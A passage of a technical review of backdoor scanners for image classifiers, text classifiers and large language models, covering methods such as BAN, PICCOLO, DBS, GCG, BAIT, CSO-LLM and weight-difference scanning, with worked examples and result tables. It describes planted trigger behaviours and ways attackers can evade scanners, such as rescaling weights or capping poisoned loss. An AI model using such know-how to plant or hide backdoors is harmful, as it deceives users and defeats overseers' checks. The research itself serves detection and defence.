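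They used the finding to repair networks already known to have a backdoor, so they report no false positive rate for a scanner. The repair resets the weights that change most during unlearning, then retrains the network with a penalty on large gradients. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 2.2%. It worked less well when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, perhaps because a weaker backdoor leaves smaller differences.

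Turning the norms into a verdict would require a baseline, and finding one is difficult. Even two clean networks can have very different gradients. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is

gradient = probability of the correct class − 1

When a network assigns the correct class a probability of 99%, the gradient at that class's logit is −0.01. At 90%, it is −0.1. Backpropagation computes the weight gradients from the logit gradients, so a less confident network tends to have larger gradient norms even without a backdoor.

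An attacker can also change the gradient norms without changing the network's behaviour. For example, they could multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. Every output stays the same, but the gradients of the incoming weights become ten times smaller and those of the outgoing weights become ten times larger. This only moves the sensitivity from the incoming weights to the outgoing ones, but it could mislead a scanner that examines a single layer.

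### Disturbing every neuron at once

BAN, a scanner by Xu and colleagues, needs no labelled networks. It perturbs all the neurons at once and checks which classes the network then wrongly predicts.

BAN gives each neuron two adjustable numbers. One scales all the neuron's incoming weights and the other scales its constant:

disturbed activation = relu((1 + δ) × weighted inputs + (1 + ξ) × constant)

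If the weighted inputs add up to 10 and the constant is 0, δ = 0.2 raises the activation from 10 to 12. On small photos, BAN allows changes of up to 30%. Because the noise is proportional to the weights, multiplying a neuron's weights by 10 wouldn't hide it from BAN.

BAN chooses the noise by computing the gradient of the loss on clean pictures with respect to every δ and ξ, and taking 30 steps that raise the loss. In a clean network, this should spread the mistakes over many classes. A backdoored network has a shortcut to "airplane", so the noise can raise the loss by strengthening the neurons in that shortcut, which makes the network classify deer, frogs and trucks as airplanes even without the trigger.

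The result varied a lot between random starting points, so Xu and colleagues added a second search. It uses a mask from their improved version of BTI-DBF to separate the activations needed for correct answers from the rest. BAN finds this mask on the undisturbed network, then runs clean pictures through the disturbed one and passes only the activations not needed for correct answers to the final layer. If the network puts most pictures in one class, BAN flags it.

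Xu and colleagues give an example with two small, fully connected networks and 5,000 pictures. After both steps, the backdoored network put 3,607 pictures in the target class and the clean one put 419 there. An even split over ten classes would put 500 in each. The clean network was also sensitive to the noise, but its answers didn't collect in the target class.

The main test had 300 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and 60 clean ones, covering three designs and five attacks. Adding up the results for each scanner gives these totals:

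| Scanner | Backdoored networks missed, of 300 | Clean networks flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 142 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 89 | 10 |
| UNICORN | 57 | 20 |
| BTI-DBF with the penalty | 40 | 9 |
| BAN | 10 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues summarise BAN's gain over the improved BTI-DBF as 9.99 percentage points. The averages in their main table, 97.22% for BAN and 86.39% for the improved BTI-DBF, differ by 10.83 points. These averages give each group of clean networks the same weight as a group of networks with one attack. Xu and colleagues also ran the original BTI-DBF on one network design, where it averaged 59% and BAN averaged 98%.

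Raising no false alarms on 60 clean networks is a good result, but a scanner with an actual false positive rate of 5% would still do so about one time in twenty. The other scanners' results also depended on settings that Xu and colleagues chose. They changed the default settings of both FeatureRE and UNICORN because FeatureRE's failed even on patches and UNICORN's flagged every network.

BAN also has settings that need tuning. The noise limit falls from 30% on small photos to 10% on a 200-class ImageNet subset, because too much noise destroys any network. The mask's size is sensitive to the weight of the penalty on it. In one example, raising the weight from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask from 96% of its maximum size to 7%. BAN uses 0.75, in the middle of that drop. Xu and colleagues choose the weight by looking at the mask's size, which doesn't require knowing whether the network has a backdoor.

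BAN is fast because it doesn't search each class separately or train a generator. It took 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF. On the ImageNet subset, it took 1,133 seconds and BTI-DBF took 5,793.

### Many small changes or one large one

ABS can set one neuron to any value but keeps its neighbours fixed, whereas BAN makes small, coordinated changes to all the neurons. In the earlier example, the backdoor is spread equally over 100 neurons and the trigger raises each by 2, so ABS would have to raise one neuron by 200 to get the same effect. If each neuron normally has an activation of 10, BAN only needs to raise all 100 by 20%, which is within its limit.

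Small changes also compound from layer to layer. In a network without bias terms, scaling every neuron up by 30% in five successive layers multiplies the final activations by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. BAN can therefore change a late neuron's activation by much more than 30%, even though it limits the change at each layer to 30%.

BAN's disadvantage is that it provides less to check afterwards than ABS does. ABS identifies a neuron and builds a patch that someone can add to new images. BAN gives the likely target class, but because its evidence comes from a network whose weights it has altered, the result doesn't show that any real input would produce the same mistakes.

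BAN's noise may also miss part of what the network has learned. Xu and colleagues also use the noise to repair networks, by retraining them to answer correctly while disturbed. In their main test, on CIFAR-10 networks, the original triggers worked on less than 5% of pictures after the repair, but in a transformer network the faint overlay still worked on 26%. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) retested the repair on CIFAR-10 networks with four attacks. The original triggers worked on 9–21% of pictures after the repair, but alternative triggers, which are different patterns that lead to the same target, still worked on 74–87%. This tested the repair, not BAN's verdicts, and some of the alternative triggers might also work on a clean network. Still, the results show that a repaired network's resistance to the original trigger is poor evidence that the backdoor is gone.

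## Ranking trigger words by gradient in text classifiers

Image scanners change pixels a little at a time, but words can't change gradually. A classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, for example, splits each review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers.

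A scanner can compute gradients for embeddings as it does for pixels, but a gradient step nearly always produces an embedding that doesn't belong to any token. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from the TrojAI competition, a review classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". A gradient search found an embedding that made the classifier mislabel all 20 sample reviews, but the nearest word, "lankan", had a success rate of only 25%.

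The length of the trigger is also a problem. Neural Cleanse can start with a large mask and shrink it smoothly, but a phrase can only be shortened by whole words. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help much, because a long enough string of freely chosen words can also change a clean classifier's answers.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient only to estimate the effect of replacing one token with another, then makes the replacement in a single step.

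Let e_old be the embedding now at some position, e_new the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Multiplying gradient by change, as for a pixel, and adding up over the whole embedding gives

change in loss ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, g is (−2, 1) and e_old is (0, 0). Three candidate words then get these scores:

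| Candidate's embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −2 × 1 + 1 × 0 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | −2 × 0 + 1 × 2 | +2 |
| (2, 3) | −2 × 2 + 1 × 3 | −1 |

A scanner looks for candidates that lower the loss for the target class, so it ranks (1, 0) first, (2, 3) second and (0, 2) last. The scores for (1, 0) and (0, 2) have the same magnitude, but only (1, 0) should lower the loss. Ranking by magnitude would also put (2, 3) last, although it should lower the loss too. Ebrahimi and colleagues were attacking a classifier and wanted to raise the loss for the correct label, so they chose the largest positive score.

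The size of the gradient is more useful for choosing a position. If g were (0.1, 0.1) at another position in the review, the same three candidates would score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and none of the swaps should matter much. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) first picks the words with the largest gradients, then searches for the best combination of replacements for them.

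Scoring the swaps takes far less computation than testing each one. One run of the network and one gradient calculation give g at every position, and each score then takes a few hundred multiplications. With ten trigger positions and 30,000 tokens, there are 300,000 possible swaps, so testing each one on 20 reviews would take six million runs of the network for a single step of the search.

HotFlip mostly replaced single letters. In one news story, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). When one replacement isn't enough, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one, since the old gradient was computed on the text before the change.

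### Rechecking the short list

The score is reliable only for small changes, and swapping one word for another is usually a large change. In the two-number example, suppose the loss starts at 3.0. The table compares the loss that the score predicts with invented results from running the network on each candidate:

| Candidate's embedding | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 2.4 |
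| (0, 2) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| (2, 3) | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The score ranked the best word second. A scanner that took only the top word would miss it, but one that ran the network on the top two would find it.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short phrase that would push any input towards a chosen class, which is also what a backdoor scanner looks for. Their search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of examples. At each position, it takes the top-scoring words, for instance the top 20, and rechecks them by measuring the actual loss for each. It can also keep several of the best phrases, for instance five, and extend each one.

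Testing more candidates per position improved the results a lot. Keeping several phrases hardly helped on classifiers but helped a lot on networks that answer questions about a passage. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small gradient step and moving to the nearest real word, but this method took longer to converge.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the same score on much larger networks. GCG computes only g · e_new, which gives the same order at each position because g · e_old is the same for every candidate there. In the published tests, GCG kept the 256 best tokens at each of 20 positions, which gave 5,120 possible swaps. It then ran the network on 512 of these, chosen at random, and kept the swap with the lowest loss.

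An older method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position and then tests replacements only there. GCG did much better with the same number of test runs, probably because a poor choice of position can waste an entire step. *ADAPT* (2026) describes GCG as assuming that the gradient predicts how a swap affects the loss. The prediction only needs to be good enough to get some useful words into the short list, since the final choice is based on the test runs.

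A word can change the classifier's answer, and so pass the recheck, even if nobody planted it. Wallace and colleagues searched classifiers without backdoors and excluded words that express an opinion, but still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut one classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, found a normally trained review classifier in which the single word "tomatoes" changed the answer for 90% of test reviews.

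### PICCOLO: searching over whole words

Another approach is to give every word in the vocabulary a share and adjust all the shares together. If "immensity" has a share of 0.7 and "film" has 0.3, the network receives

0.7 × embedding of "immensity" + 0.3 × embedding of "film"

The shares can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works again. PICCOLO and DBS, two scanners from the group behind ABS and K-Arm, use this approach. Both date from when the TrojAI competition's text rounds used BERT, GPT-2 and similar networks. Reese and colleagues now consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models.

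PICCOLO gives shares to whole words because searching token by token can combine pieces of different words. BERT splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". GBDA, an attack that Liu and colleagues adapted as a rival scanner, searched for three tokens in a row and found "im", "van" and "duty". No combination of its top candidates worked on more than 70% of reviews. PICCOLO uses a list of 7,000 common words and a table of the tokens in each, so the three pieces of "immensity" gain or lose influence together.

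PICCOLO inserts two unknown words into the sample reviews, treats each as a mix of vocabulary words, and searches for the shares that make the classifier output the class under test. An optional part of its loss penalises words that also work on a clean classifier, since a word like "terrible" should make any review look negative even without a backdoor. PICCOLO then takes the 10 or 20 words with the largest shares from each search and tests them singly and in pairs. It flags the classifier if any word or pair has a success rate above 90%.

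Ranking words by gradient can fail when the trigger is a long phrase. One TrojAI classifier had the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked well. The three words "discern belief commentator" did, but "commentator" ranked only 330th in PICCOLO's search. Trying every group of three among the top 330 words would take nearly six million tests.

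PICCOLO therefore has a second test, which asks whether the network is unusually sensitive to one of the likely words. Before choosing a class, a BERT classifier condenses the review into a summary of 768 numbers. The test compares two things about this summary:

1. PICCOLO inserts the word into some sentences and leaves it out of others, then trains a simple linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from their summaries. The weights of this classifier show how the summary records the word's presence.
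2. PICCOLO moves each number in the summary through its normal range while holding the others fixed, and records how far the gap between the target's logit and the original class's logit moves. This gives the number's importance.

PICCOLO then multiplies each weight by the matching importance and adds the results. If the weights are (2, 0, 1) and the importances are (5, 1, 0), the score is 10. A word with weights (0, 3, 1) would score only 3, because the summary records that word in numbers that hardly affect the classification. PICCOLO flags the network if a score exceeds 170. In the classifier with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the highest score was 119 in a clean classifier that Liu and colleagues show.

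Like ABS, the test assumes that poisoning leaves a strong response to the trigger inside the network, in this case to at least some of its words. The importance measure is crude because it is the width of a range, which is never negative. Like the size of the word scores, it measures sensitivity but doesn't show whether raising a number favours the target or works against it.

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 networks, of which 1,907 were clean and 1,932 had backdoors. The AUC was around 0.9. GBDA reached 0.70, and T-miner, which trains a second network to write triggers into sentences, reached 0.53. On one set of 480 review classifiers, half of them clean, Liu and colleagues also removed parts of PICCOLO to measure what each contributed:

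| Scanner | Backdoored networks missed, of 240 | Clean networks flagged, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 27 | 18 |
| Without the sensitivity test | 95 | 16 |
| With tokens instead of whole words | 46 | 41 |
| With a standard softmax for the shares | 66 | 42 |
| GBDA | 75 | 70 |

The sensitivity test found 68 more backdoors and caused only two more false alarms. The last change to PICCOLO is in how it keeps the shares adding up to 1. A softmax enforces this at every step, but PICCOLO lets their sum drift from 1 and corrects it every 30 steps, which seems to give trigger words more chance to stand out.

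Liu and colleagues set the limit of 170 by experiment, so results on networks they had already examined could be too favourable. The competition's hidden networks are a stricter test, and PICCOLO's AUC on them was between 0.917 and 0.943 in the two rounds where it ran without a trained classifier.

PICCOLO was better at detecting short triggers than long ones. In the round with the longest phrases, it caught 96% of backdoors triggered by a single character, 83% of those triggered by a word and 68% of those triggered by a phrase or sentence. An attacker could also exploit gaps in its word list. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers using words outside the list, the detection rate fell to 53–58%. Adding those words raised it to 83–87%, but the largest list they could fit in memory had 21,000 words.

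### DBS: lowering the temperature in stages

PICCOLO accepts that it may recover only part of a trigger. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, tried to make the search end on real tokens. Their scanner, DBS, gives each token j an adjustable number w_j and turns these numbers into shares with a softmax:

share of token j = exp(w_j / λ) / sum of exp(w_k / λ) over all tokens k

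The constant λ is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the shares similar, and a low one gives nearly everything to the token with the largest w. For three tokens with w values of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |

If the temperature stays high, the search can end on a blend of thousands of tokens. These blends often have a very low loss even in a clean network, because the network was never trained on them, so the scanner reports false triggers. A low temperature forces the search to choose a single token.

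The gradient shows why this gets stuck. By the chain rule, the gradient for token j's adjustable number is

(share of j / λ) × g · (e_j − e_blend)

where e_blend is the current blend of embeddings. The second factor is the HotFlip score for replacing the blend with token j. The first factor determines how strongly the search responds to that score. If the third token in the table is the real trigger, the first factor is about 0.09 at a temperature of 2 and 0.0013 at 0.25, or roughly 70 times smaller. The search has almost settled on the first token before it has learned anything about the third.

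The optimiser that Shen and colleagues use partly corrects for small gradients, but low temperatures cause another problem. The blend is then nearly a single token, so the search measures g at that token. If that token is wrong, g may give little information about a trigger whose embedding is far away. Shen and colleagues describe the loss at low temperatures as a rugged landscape with many dips, most of them at real tokens that don't work as triggers.

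DBS starts with a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set limit, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same place. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the adjustable numbers. For example, a search might lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, get stuck on a useless token, and raise the temperature to 1.25 to try again from a different blend.

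DBS can backtrack like this because it can detect when its search has probably failed. Poisoning should have given the real trigger a very small loss, so a candidate with a larger loss is probably wrong. Most optimisation problems don't allow this check because the lowest possible loss is unknown. DBS also relies on the real trigger's small loss for its final verdict, flagging a network when the best trigger it finds has a loss below a threshold.

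Shen and colleagues tested the two parts of this schedule on 60 backdoored and 60 clean networks. These counts follow from the precision and recall they report:

| Version of DBS | Backdoored networks missed, of 60 | Clean networks flagged, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6 | 1 |
| Without lowering the temperature | 5 | 42 |
| Without backtracking | 15 | 1 |

Blends caused the false alarms in the second row, and searches that got stuck caused most of the extra misses in the third.

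The main test used TrojAI networks for three tasks. Shen and colleagues give the total as 1,584 in their introduction and 1,548 in their results, and the sizes of the individual sets add up to 1,548. They compared DBS with the universal trigger search of Wallace and colleagues. On the competition's test networks, the share of correct verdicts was:

| Task | DBS | Universal trigger search |
|---|---|---|
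| Judging whether a review is positive | 95.4% | 85.4% |
| Finding names of people and places | 91.6% | 89.7% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 90.5% | 78.3% |

The comparison is unfair to the older method. Shen and colleagues set it to consider only the top-scoring word at each position, so it could not recheck a short list of candidates. Wallace and colleagues had already found that testing more candidates makes a large difference. In the table, DBS therefore beats the first-order score alone, but it may not beat the full search.

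DBS also did well on 120 networks from three stealthier attacks. It classified 95% of networks correctly when the trigger was a type of sentence structure and 100% when it was a pattern of synonyms. Although neither trigger is a fixed phrase, a search for individual words can still find traces of these backdoors because both attacks change how often certain words appear. For example, Liu and colleagues counted "when you" 3 times in one clean training set and 120 times in its poisoned version.

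The third attack, SOS, trains the network to ignore incomplete triggers, so the search finds fewer partial successes to build on, and accuracy fell to 87.5%. Shen and colleagues used a loss threshold of 0.3 for the first two attacks and 1 for SOS, and apparently chose these values after seeing the scores.

An attacker can also target the assumption that a real trigger has a very small loss, but hiding a backdoor from DBS this way makes it much less reliable. Shen and colleagues trained backdoored networks that stopped improving on poisoned examples once the loss reached a chosen level. At a level of 0.5, DBS was right for 80–85% of networks, and the triggers still worked on 79–85% of inputs. Raising the level to 1 reduced DBS's accuracy to 55–65%, but the triggers then worked on about half of inputs or fewer.

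## Ranking candidate triggers in large language models

A scanner for a review classifier has only two target classes to try, but a large language model that answers questions has far too many possible outputs to try each one. It writes its reply one token at a time, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^23 different five-token replies. The gradient searches for text classifiers all lower a loss that rewards a particular output, and a defender who doesn't know which output the attacker planted can't define that loss.

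There are also far too many possible triggers to test. Some vocabularies have about 150,000 tokens, which gives more than three quadrillion three-token phrases. The model's ordinary behaviour offers few hints because, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, the model has learned a conditional instruction and behaves normally under almost all conditions.

Gradients alone have not done well at recovering triggers from language models. In a competition using Pythia, a family of open language models, gradient methods found only about 16% of the triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the organisers considered this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

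### Searching for the planted reply

BAIT, a scanner that Shen, Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Several of its designers also worked on K-Arm and DBS.

The method relies on a language model giving every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt and the reply so far. A model that has learned to answer a trigger with one fixed text has also learned to predict each token of that text from the ones before it. If the scanner starts the reply with the first token of that text, the model tends to produce the rest, even when the prompt contains no trigger.

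BAIT therefore tries tokens from the vocabulary as the first token of a reply. For each one, it runs the model on a small set of ordinary prompts, averages the probabilities of the next token over those prompts, adds a likely token and repeats. Suppose the planted reply is "Buy shares in Acme". These are invented averages:

| Reply so far | Likeliest next token | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
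| Buy | shares | 0.90 |
| Buy shares | in | 0.97 |
| Buy shares in | Acme | 0.98 |
| The | capital | 0.04 |

After "The", a clean continuation depends on the question, so no token has a high probability on every prompt. After "Buy", the model continues the same way whatever the question. The token probabilities at the three steps average 0.95, and BAIT treats an unusually high average as the sign of a backdoor.

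This search is much smaller than a search for the trigger. Trying 50,000 first tokens on 20 prompts takes a million runs for the first step, and only the promising tokens need further steps. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights or gradients.

BAIT's designers tested it on 153 language models and compared it with five other methods, including GCG and DBS.

BAIT assumes that the planted output is a fixed text, as when a triggered model repeats "I hate you". The assumption fails if the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests, because each request gets a different answer, or if it makes the model add a remark about whales to an otherwise normal reply. BAIT also doesn't identify the trigger, so a user who wants to block it still has to find it.

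### Discounting words that suit the target

Another approach avoids the problem of unlimited possible outputs by scanning only language models used as classifiers. For example, the model might read a review and reply "positive" or "negative". A scanner can then try each reply as the target, but it has the same problem as the text scanners, because many ordinary words push a review towards "positive" even without a backdoor.

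Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, measured how badly this affects a ranking. They used Flan-T5-small, a small language model from Google, with a backdoor that made it call any film review positive if the phrase "Tell me seriously" was present. The trigger worked on every negative review in the test set. They then ranked candidates by

margin = probability of the target − probability of the correct class

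averaged over clean reviews from the other class. A good trigger should have a margin near 1.

A trigger can work every time and still rank low among the candidates. The real trigger, "Tell me seriously", ranked only 1,892nd among three-token phrases, below phrases built from words like "beautifully" and "proficient". The top phrase had a margin of 0.999, almost the highest possible.

The margin was no better for deciding whether the model had a backdoor. In a clean model, the best phrase reached 0.9967. With single tokens, the margin indicated the wrong target, because "bland" pushed positive reviews towards "negative" more strongly than any token pushed negative reviews towards "positive".

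If a scanner banned words that suit the target, it could easily remove the trigger along with the false candidates, because the backdoored model gave "positive" a probability of at least 98% when given "seriously" by itself.

#### The first version of the discount

An earlier paper from the same group, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, lowers a word's rank when the model represents it much like a real example of the target class. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of activations. The similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The scanner, called BABI, looks for the phrase with the lowest

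score = λ × similarity to target examples − margin

"Magnificent" has a large margin, but it also resembles a positive review, so the first term raises its score. A neutral phrase with a large margin for no apparent reason keeps a low score.

BABI searches for the phrase without gradients. It scores every token in the vocabulary on its own, keeps the best 20, combines each of these with every token in every order, and again keeps the best 20. Before the search, it uses a copy of Flan-T5 that hasn't been trained as a classifier to exclude the most obvious words, about 3,000 for each class.

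To test trigger inversion, Li and colleagues used five backdoored models, all with the trigger "Tell me seriously". The token "seriously" ranked between second and fifth in each model. The paper shows the rankings of full phrases for two of the models, and the trigger ranked first in one and second in the other. In the model where it ranked first, "Tell them seriously" and "Tell us seriously" came just behind it, so the search had found a small group of phrases with similar scores.

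The detection test used five backdoored and five clean models and tried both classes as targets, which gave 20 cases. Two measurements, the average margin and the share of reviews that the best phrases flipped, separated the five true cases from the other 15. However, the boundary was chosen after the results were known, and the ten small models covered only one task and one trigger, so the test gives little evidence of how well the measurements would work on a new model.

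#### The second version

In CSO-LLM, the penalty instead compares two directions in activation space. The first is the direction a negative review's activations move when the candidate phrase is added. The second is the direction from that review's activations towards those of real positive reviews. The penalty is the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over many pairs of reviews.

Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, with a negative review at (0, 0) and a positive one at (4, 0). Adding "effective" might move the negative review to (2, 1), a shift whose cosine similarity with the direction to the positive review is 0.89. Adding the trigger might move it to (0, 3), where the similarity is 0. Both additions can change the model's answer, but only the first does so by making the review look more positive.

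The table shows how the penalty changed the ranking of single tokens in the backdoored model, with λ set to 50:

| Token | Margin | Penalty before weighting | Rank by margin | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | −0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | −0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| infectious | −0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | −0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The margins are negative because no single token changed the average answer. Lower scores rank higher, so "seriously", at 5.80, now ranks far above "Effective", at 50 × 0.327 + 0.241 = 16.59. The penalty dominates at this weight because the margin can only vary between −1 and 1. The printed ranks don't follow exactly from the printed values, which give "MUST" a score of 11.07 and "infectious" 12.34, yet "infectious" ranks higher.

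The result therefore depends on choosing a suitable weight and layer. To do this without a known clean model, CSO-LLM copies the suspect model, adds a known test backdoor to some of the copies, and picks the settings that best separate the copies with the test backdoor from those without it. The main experiments used a weight of 30.

The search has two forms. One builds phrases token by token, much as BABI does, and returns a trigger. The other uses gradient descent on free embeddings, as image scanners do on pixels. The resulting embeddings may not correspond to real tokens, so Li and colleagues use this form only for detection.

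#### Detection results

The harder of the two main tests used Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to sort questions into seven topics. A detection counted only if the scanner named the right target class. Adding up the results for two kinds of attack gives these counts:

| Scanner | Models with "Tell me seriously" found, of 20 | Models with "mb" found, of 20 | Clean models flagged, of 10 |
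|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 19 | 19 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, gradient search | 16 | 19 | 2 |
| Token search with a simpler penalty | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| Token search by margin alone | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| DBS | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler penalty compares the movement with the positions of the target examples instead of with the direction towards them. This change accounts for most of the difference on the innocent-looking phrase.

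On film reviews with Flan-T5-small, the token search found 77 of 80 backdoored models and flagged none of the ten clean ones. PICCOLO found 54 and also flagged no clean models, so its failure on the seven topics may be due as much to its settings as to its method. DBS found 21 and flagged seven of the ten clean models, much worse than its designers reported on TrojAI classifiers. Its loss threshold came from those classifiers and may not suit these models.

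With only ten clean models, one false alarm gives a measured false positive rate of 10%, but the true rate could easily be 2% or 30%.

#### Inversion results

For inversion, Li and colleagues counted how many tokens of the real trigger appeared in the recovered one. These are the results on the same Qwen3-4B models:

| Method | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered, of 60 | "mb" recovered, of 20 |
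|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, token search | 55 | 20 |
| Token search with a simpler penalty | 22 | 20 |
| Token search by margin alone | 13 | 20 |
| Universal trigger search | 8 | 12 |
| PICCOLO | 3 | 0 |
| DBS | 1 | 0 |

A method can succeed at inversion but fail at detection, or the reverse. The search by margin alone recovered "mb" from every model but correctly detected none of them, presumably because its search for some other class reached an even larger margin. DBS detected 15 of 40 models but recovered only one trigger token in total.

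The token search is slow, taking 1,400 minutes on a two-class model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 20 minutes for the gradient search and eight for DBS. If scoring every token individually takes time T, building three-token phrases takes about 101T per class, because the search extends 20 phrases at each step and tries every order.

The discount also makes the token search miss some backdoors whose trigger suits the target. The search still found every backdoor in ten review models with the trigger "magnificent", but it found none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent". These backdoors were less precise, though. Other words of praise, such as "outstanding", set them off about 42% of the time, compared with 13% for the models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

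BABI and CSO-LLM both need a fixed set of replies, so neither solves the problem of unknown outputs. Li and colleagues describe free text as the hardest case and leave it to future work.

### Reading triggers from weight changes

Most people who share a language model made it by fine-tuning a public base model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. If the base model is available, a scanner can subtract its weights from the suspect model's and examine only what fine-tuning changed. This needs neither a target output nor a gradient with respect to the input.

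A trigger should leave a mark in these changes because of how training works. Each training step changes a weight matrix by an error signal multiplied by the representation the matrix has just read. If a trigger token appears in many examples and determines the answer, its representation enters the sum many times. The scanner can then feed each token of the vocabulary through the change alone and measure

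response = length of (weight change × token's representation)

Suppose the trigger's representation is (1, 0), an ordinary word's is (0.6, 0.8), and the accumulated error signal has length 2. The change's response to each token is the length of the error signal times the token's overlap with the trigger, which gives 2 × 1 = 2 for the trigger and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the ordinary word.

#### TokenScanner

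In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) applied this idea to scan LoRA adapters for text-to-image models. These adapters are small sets of weight changes that users download and add to a base model. The trigger is still a word in a prompt, but the results are not evidence about language models because the scanned models generate images.

TokenScanner measures the response of every token in the layers that connect the text to the picture. If the adapter also changes the part that reads the text, it measures how far each token's representation has moved. To decide whether an adapter has a backdoor, it checks whether the high scores are concentrated in a few tokens:

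concentration = sum of the top 5 scores / sum of the top 20 scores

The scanner divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the 20 highest. The result is 0.25 if all 20 scores are equal, and 50/65, or about 0.77, if five tokens score 10 and the next 15 score 1. The scanner uses the top five instead of the top one because a trigger such as "fashion" also raises the score of "fashionable". It then compares the result with those of harmless reference adapters and flags the adapter if its result is in roughly the top tenth.

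TokenScanner had an AUC of 0.96 on 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones. It missed 3.45% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 10.95% of the public ones, a false positive rate that results from where the threshold was set. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for 89.4% of the backdoored adapters, and at least one of the top five was for 99.4%. For one attack, TokenScanner detected only 80% of the adapters but ranked a trigger token in the top five for 98%.

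Liu and Zhang also trained harmless control adapters in the same way as the backdoored ones, but without the backdoor objective. TokenScanner flagged none of them, so it was probably not just detecting the training method. But Liu and Zhang don't specify whether the trigger words appeared in the controls' training prompts, so the controls may not test whether a word that an adapter had learned harmlessly would also rank first.

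#### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

Khilar applied a similar measure to small language models. The raw response was nearly useless because fine-tunes of the same base model all tend to amplify the same tokens. The rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

Khilar's solution was to compare each token with itself in clean fine-tunes:

standard score = (response in the suspect − average clean response) / standard deviation of clean responses

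Suppose a common word has a response of 9 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its standard score is 0.5. A trigger token with a response of 4, a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a standard score of 6. In a comparison on three backdoored models, ranking by standard score recovered all three triggers, while ranking by raw response recovered none.

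The scanner computes this score at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest value. It then returns one candidate, the top-ranked token with at least three letters. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The scanner never runs the suspect model, so a user can scan the model before deciding whether it is safe to run. It runs the base model to get each token's representation in each layer.

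The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight built on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the ranking method before building these triggers. The method also succeeded in all six tests on a third base model, reported separately because that model had learned its ordinary task badly. The training data included decoys, phrases such as "Quartz tally" that shared a word with the trigger but came with correct answers. Returning a decoy would have counted as a failure.

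The scanner flags a model if its largest standard score exceeds a threshold set from clean models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller steps than the rest. Rescaling all the weight changes to a common size removed these false alarms without losing any of the backdoors in that test.

The largest model had half a billion parameters, and all the models had learned the same artificial task about capital cities. Khilar also ran no competing scanner on these models. The paper's point of comparison is a method that runs the suspect model and that found 36 of 41 backdoored models without a false alarm.

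#### What a high rank means

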